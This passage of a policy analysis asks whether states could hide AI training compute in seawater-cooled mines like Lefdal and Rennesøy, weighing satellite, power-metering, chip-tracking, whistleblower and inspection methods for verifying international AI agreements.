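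They consider an ordinary-looking industrial building easier still, because deliveries and staff there attract no attention, but they accept that both kinds of land site may be easier to find than a seabed site once they are running. Their paper calculates heat, sound and construction traces only for underwater sites and discusses underground ones briefly in its conclusion. The ranking is a reasonable judgement about difficulty and cost, but it isn't an estimate of how likely an inspector would be to find a data center in a mine.

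*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes geophysical sensing to detect the digging, but says it may not distinguish a data center from any other excavation. Koopmanschap and Barten say seismic sensors might pick up the vibration of compressors and fans, but only from close by, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. A seawater-cooled site would probably produce less vibration to detect, because its main cooling system has no compressors.

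Because of such limits, the *Mechanisms* paper recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, while more than 80% of data center power goes to work other than AI, so a search for data centers would mostly find the wrong ones. The paper also predicts that developers will get better at spreading one training run over many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would hold 100,000 in total, and each site would need about 6 MW. Rennesøy could already handle twice that load. Inspectors who looked only at the biggest caverns would miss such a network.

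*Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies more on people revealing a hidden site than on satellite images and inspections, which it treats as supplements because a determined state could get around either one. It argues that building underground would probably cost more and involve more accomplices than building in the open, and any of them could talk. Published lists of contributors run from 287 names for GPT-4 to 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and these generally leave out the people who build and maintain data centers. Suppliers could also provide information, since an order for a dozen 7.5 MW heat exchangers would be unusual for a buyer with an old mine.

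The argument about accomplices is plausible but untested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a state could restrict the project to a small, closely watched group, and that AI systems may take over much of the engineering. Commercial sites give another reason for doubt. Lefdal runs with about 47 staff, whereas Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the construction workforce for one very large site in Texas at a few thousand. The comparison is rough because the Texas site is more than ten times the size of Lefdal, but fitting out an existing mine plausibly takes fewer builders than starting on bare ground.

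Inspectors should also consider the unused parts of sites a state has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its design documents to rule out hidden rooms and piping. A mine like Lefdal, which has six levels and computers on only one, is an obvious place to do the same.

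### Where the 10 MW figure comes from

Parshall writes that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 MW. If that held for every kind of site, Lefdal, Rennesøy and Boyers would all be too large to hide.

Parshall's source is Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, which relies on a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers from satellite images. The program recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this pattern to cooling towers, which stand out beside a building as small as a 10 MW data center (about 2,000 square metres).

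Neither the test nor the explanation covers a mine cooled with seawater, which has no such building or towers. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and assumes nobody is trying to hide, and that visual surveillance fails underground. They conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The contracted capacity at Lefdal falls within that range.

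The 10 MW figure is therefore a fair guide to sites that release their heat through equipment in the open. It probably applies to Boyers but not to Lefdal. At Rennesøy, it would depend on whether an analyst recognised the purpose of a small plant on a quay.

Parshall's method is more useful here because it detects electricity use, and a site needs electricity whatever its heat sink. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro looked for differences between the power entering parts of its network and the power its customers' meters recorded. Cannabis growers had been stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and Parshall estimates that they did so at some 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kW each. The utility cut the theft by more than 80%. An unexplained load of 40 MW should be far easier to find than one of 40 kW.

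BC Hydro wanted to find the growers, however, while a government running a secret data center would control or influence the grid company. Parshall limits the method to cases where the inspector can trust the measurements, and leaves out sites that generate their own power. Inspectors would therefore need their own meters on the high-voltage lines or some other check on the utility's records.

### Are the commercial sites a fair guide to secret ones?

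The commercial sites show that the cooling works. Lefdal has 40 MW online and needs no new technology to reach the full 80 MW, since the operator is already building the rest. A state would also be free of some commercial limits, because it wouldn't need to win customers and could accept a higher PUE.

Lefdal and Rennesøy are still not full after many years, mostly because their operators have had to wait for customers. Each operator can fit out a new hall in about a year or less, so a state that already had the chips could probably fill a site much faster. Its slowest step would be the grid connection, which held back both Norwegian sites.

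Getting the chips might be harder than cooling them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Filling 80 MW with H100s would take about 6% of that million. If chip tracking worked from the start of an agreement, a state could fill a hidden site only with chips it had set aside beforehand.

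A second objection is that Lefdal and Rennesøy depend on an unusual combination of existing caverns, nearby deep cold water and a strong grid. This objection is strong for air-cooled servers but weaker for the newest liquid-cooled ones, which do not need cold water. But a site that uses outside air instead loses much of what makes Lefdal hard to see.

The most important objection is that nobody has tested whether a search would find these sites. All eight operators advertise, so their sites don't provide a test. Epoch AI's database doesn't either, because Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. A site's absence from satellite-based estimates shows only that one method can't measure it. Inspectors with power records, shipping data and informants might find it quickly.

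A blind trial would help to settle whether such a site could be found. Analysts who had never heard of Lefdal could receive satellite images, grid maps and customs records for western Norway, with the company's own publicity removed, and try to find every large data center in the region. If they found the mine from its 132 kV connection or its seawater pipes, there would be much less reason to worry about such sites. If they missed it, inspectors would know that tens of thousands of chips could escape that kind of search. Until someone runs such a trial, Lefdal provides good evidence about cooling but little about whether a similar site could stay hidden.

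### How many comparable places exist?

The closest published counts do not measure how many caverns lie near cold water and a strong grid. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, but it includes all kinds of facilities and probably misses many in China. Parshall counts about 50 American industrial sites that draw 150 MW or more on average. A 30 MW data center behind the meter at one of these sites would add at most a fifth to its load, so grid records alone might not reveal it.

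The most relevant figure is Guizhou Daily's count of about 150 usable Cold War shelters in one inland province, though the article doesn't give their sizes or distances from water. The count suggests that large underground spaces are common in some countries and that cold water is the scarcer requirement. Of the eight sites, only the two in Norway have both.

Because such sites are rare, inspectors also have a shorter list to check. For a coastal country, they could start with old mines and military stores, then set aside any that lie far from both deep water and a high-voltage line. They need fewer visits to find a hidden site if a state has divided its chips among several places. Suppose inspectors have a list of 150 candidates and choose at random. If one of them holds 80 MW of computers, the inspectors must visit 143 to have a 95% chance of finding it. If ten of them hold 8 MW each, 38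 visits give the same chance of finding at least one.

Both results assume that every visit to an occupied site reveals the computers and that the list is complete. Old records would not include caverns that a state dug to hide computers, and Tencent excavated its tunnels in only four months.
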